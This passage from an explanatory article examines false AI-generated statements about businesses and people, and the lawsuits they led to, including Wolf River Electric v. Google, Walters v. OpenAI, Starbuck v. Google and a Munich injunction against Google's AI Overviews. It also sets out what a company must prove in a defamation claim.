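If an incorrect claim comes from a directory or the company's own website, the company's owner can try to get that page corrected. If the model invented the claim, there is no page to correct, so the owner can only publish the right fact and hope that the next search finds it.

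Publishing evidence is enough to fix an unsupported claim only if the claim is true, and the owner knows whether it is but the auditor doesn't. If an assistant writes that the Leeds plumber has traded since 1998 but the firm opened in 2003, the owner should publish the later date. An auditor who repeats the test while the assistant still gives 1998 will then find evidence against the claim and relabel it as incorrect, so the owner's correction would raise the measured error rate.

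A published correction needs to state the actual fact. In the Xarumei experiment, an official FAQ denied rumors but withheld figures, and several assistants still repeated invented figures.

### Reporting an error to the developer

The most direct way to correct a wrong address or closing time is to edit the listing in OpenAI's service for businesses, although ChatGPT may not use the corrected version. A listing is also an awkward place to deny a false claim, such as one about a lawsuit that never happened.

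According to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025), executives at a Minnesota solar company tried to correct false statements about the company through Google's own tools, and sued when this failed.

### Wolf River Electric v. Google

Wolf River Electric sells and installs solar panels. In September 2024 its employees searched for the company on Google and found an AI Overview stating that Wolf River "is currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over deceptive sales practices, including hidden fees and high-pressure tactics. The attorney general had never sued the company.

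*LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), the complaint with which Wolf River Electric began the case, reviews the four sources that the overview cited. The attorney general's 2022 announcement, which named ten parties to a solar lawsuit, and a radio station's report on the same case did not mention Wolf River. The other two sources, a newspaper article about hidden solar fees and a customer review, did not report a lawsuit against the company. Google's system most likely combined a real lawsuit against other solar firms with pages about Wolf River.

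The false claim changed with the wording of the search. One version dated the lawsuit to 2022 and another to March 2024, while a third implied that Wolf River was among the companies that had returned $300,000 to consumers. Google's search box also suggested "wolf river electric lawsuit" to people who typed the company's name.

Surveys suggest that many people check an AI recommendation by searching for the company on Google. Wolf River's customers found the false claim at exactly that step. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* describes several who withdrew in March 2025:

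- On March 3, a customer canceled a $39,680 system after a Google search.
- On March 5, another canceled a $150,000 contract, although the chief executive had explained that the claims were false.
- On March 11, a nonprofit ended projects worth $174,044 and cited lawsuits by the attorney general's office.

These are the clearest published examples of sales that a company says it lost to a false AI statement, but they are far smaller than the damages Wolf River claims. PPC Land puts the canceled contracts named in the case at $388,000. Wolf River told Google in March 2025 that it had lost $24.7 million in 2024, and in June it estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. The three cancellations happened in 2025, so they can't be part of the 2024 loss. To recover close to the full amount, Wolf River would have to show how many other customers left because of the overview rather than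 prices, interest rates or a competitor.

Google responded that mistakes can happen with new technology and that it "acted quickly to fix it". PPC Land reports that a search for "wolf river electric complaint" still returned the false claim about a lawsuit on November 11, 2025. Google may have fixed the answers to some searches and missed others.

So far the courts appear to have ruled only on where to hear the case, not on the statements themselves. Wolf River sued in state court, and Google moved the case to federal court on June 9, 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) reports that Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back on January 9, 2026, because Google had moved it too late. Google had 30 days to do so once it knew that enough money was at stake, and that period began in March with the letter claiming $24.7 million.

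The main open question is fault. Wolf River seems not to be a public figure, so it needs to show only that Google was negligent, or failed to take reasonable care. No one has yet settled what reasonable care requires of a company whose software writes a new summary for each search.

### What a company must prove

Wolf River's main claim is defamation, which covers false statements that damage a reputation. The rules vary by state and country. In American law, a company generally has to show that the statement was false, was about the company, would damage its reputation, and reached someone else, which lawyers call publication. It also has to show that the defendant was at fault and, usually, that the statement caused harm.

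Defamation law does little about false claims that a company holds an accreditation. If an assistant recommends a plumber and wrongly says the plumber holds a gas license, the plumber has no defamation claim, because the statement makes the plumber look better. A customer harmed by a badly fitted boiler has no defamation claim either, because the statement wasn't about the customer.

If the assistant instead writes that a licensed plumber has no license, the plumber has a much better case. The plumber can use the official register to prove that the statement is false, and an accusation of unlicensed gas work would damage any plumber's reputation. Publication is harder to prove, because the plumber's own screenshot shows only what the assistant told the plumber, and other people may have received different answers. The plumber would need a customer who had read the claim.

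That customer would also help prove harm, although some states don't require proof of a specific loss for certain serious accusations. A dated letter to the developer and evidence that the same answer kept appearing afterward would strengthen the plumber's case on fault.

Most of the errors in the audits would not support a defamation suit. A plumber can lose work because of a wrong phone number or closing time, but neither error accuses the plumber of anything. The number of incorrect claims in an audit is therefore a poor guide to how many businesses could sue. Companies have also sued under other laws. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that the New York Times and other publishers have brought trademark claims against AI platforms for falsely attributing AI-written content to them.

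### Disclaimers and fault in American courts

AI developers warn users that answers can be wrong, and these warnings helped OpenAI win *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had given a journalist false information about Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia. The journalist did not believe it, and the Georgia court held that a statement is not defamatory if its reader doesn't take it as fact.

A later Delaware ruling in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026), explains why the Georgia decision may not help developers in every case. The Georgia court ruled after both sides had gathered evidence. OpenAI's expert had testified about the warnings, and Walters had not rebutted the testimony. Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault because it marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could invent things. But he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this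 particular answer would probably be false.

Robert Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, sued Google over 22 statements that its AI products generated about him between August and October 2025, including invented accusations of sexual assault. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, relying partly on its warnings, but Judge Adams refused on July 24, 2026. The court did not yet know what the warnings said or who had seen them, and Delaware law does not require proof that readers believed a statement.

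As a public figure, Starbuck must prove that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. He wrote to Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, before any of the 22 statements. If those letters identified the same falsehoods and the responsible staff did nothing, that could be evidence of recklessness.

This was an early ruling. Among other arguments, Starbuck cited an answer from Google's AI that put the number of people it had given false information about him at 2,843,917. Google objected that he was calling the AI unreliable while relying on its figure. The judge let the figure stand for now because a Delaware court at this stage applies a very low standard, asking only whether the plaintiff's account is possible. The court did not decide whether an AI answer can be defamatory, because Google had assumed so for the purposes of its motion.

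A third case raises a similar issue. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Illinois allowed part of James Keene's suit to proceed in September 2026. Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, says AI Overviews continued to call him a convicted murderer long after he told Google this was false.

Eugene Volokh, a law professor who tracks these cases, argues in Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* that a developer could be liable if it ignores a specific warning about a false statement. He also argues that private individuals and companies could recover proven losses if the developer designed the system negligently. Developers may not be able to rely on Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what others post. The Hoover Institution's *Can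 AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with Volokh, argues that the law doesn't cover AI-generated text. Google did not include Section 230 among its three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's case.

Developers still have a serious defense on fault. An assistant can describe any business in the country, in different words each time, and no developer could have people check every sentence in advance. If a single false claim proved negligence, every developer would be negligent. Holding developers liable for ignoring complaints avoids much of this problem, but it requires them to judge who is telling the truth. A firm that the attorney general really had sued could also demand that Google remove the claim.

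The courts may take years to resolve these questions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counted only nine such suits in American courts by June 2026. The two newest allege that an AI summary exaggerated accusations in real documents, which makes them more like ordinary disputes with a newspaper. Nina Brown, a media law professor at Syracuse University, told reporters that she expects developers to settle the cases they are likely to lose. If she is right, few of the strongest claims will lead to rulings that set precedents.

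### The Munich injunction

On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich, Germany, ordered Google to stop repeating false claims about two related publishing companies (LG München I, 2026). In January, searches that combined a company name with the German word for "scam" had produced AI Overviews linking the publishers to subscription traps and demands for money that customers had already paid. The publishers said the information came from pages about unrelated firms.

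On February 2, the publishers' lawyers sent Google a letter and an email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and pointed them to an online form, which they then filled in. According to the publishers, a search on February 10 still produced much the same text. On February 24, Google asked for more information. The overview eventually changed, and a later version included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

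Google argued that it was only a search engine displaying other people's information, so it was responsible only if it ignored notice of an obvious violation. It said the complaint had not shown an obvious violation, because one of the publishers did not appear in the overview by name and review sites contained real complaints about unfulfilled subscriptions and poor customer service. Google also argued that no court order was needed because the disputed text was gone.

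The court rejected the main defense and held that the overview was Google's own content, so Google could not use the European rules that protect search engines and hosts of other people's material. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* lists the court's reasons: the overviews use their own wording, they can contain claims that appear in no source, and people harmed by them would otherwise have no legal remedy.

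The court banned eight of the ten claims that the first publisher challenged and seven of the nine that the second challenged. The order carries fines of up to €250,000 per violation, but it is a preliminary injunction and does not compensate the publishers for lost sales. The court also noted that European data protection law, which gives individuals some control over information about them, does not cover companies.

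Google called the errors narrow and specific and plans to appeal, according to TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*, which cites Reuters. Forrester (2026) reports in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* that by late October, two German courts were treating AI answers as the platform's own speech. Volokh thinks an American court would probably analyze the Munich case much the same way, but that the publishers would find it harder to get a temporary injunction in the United States.
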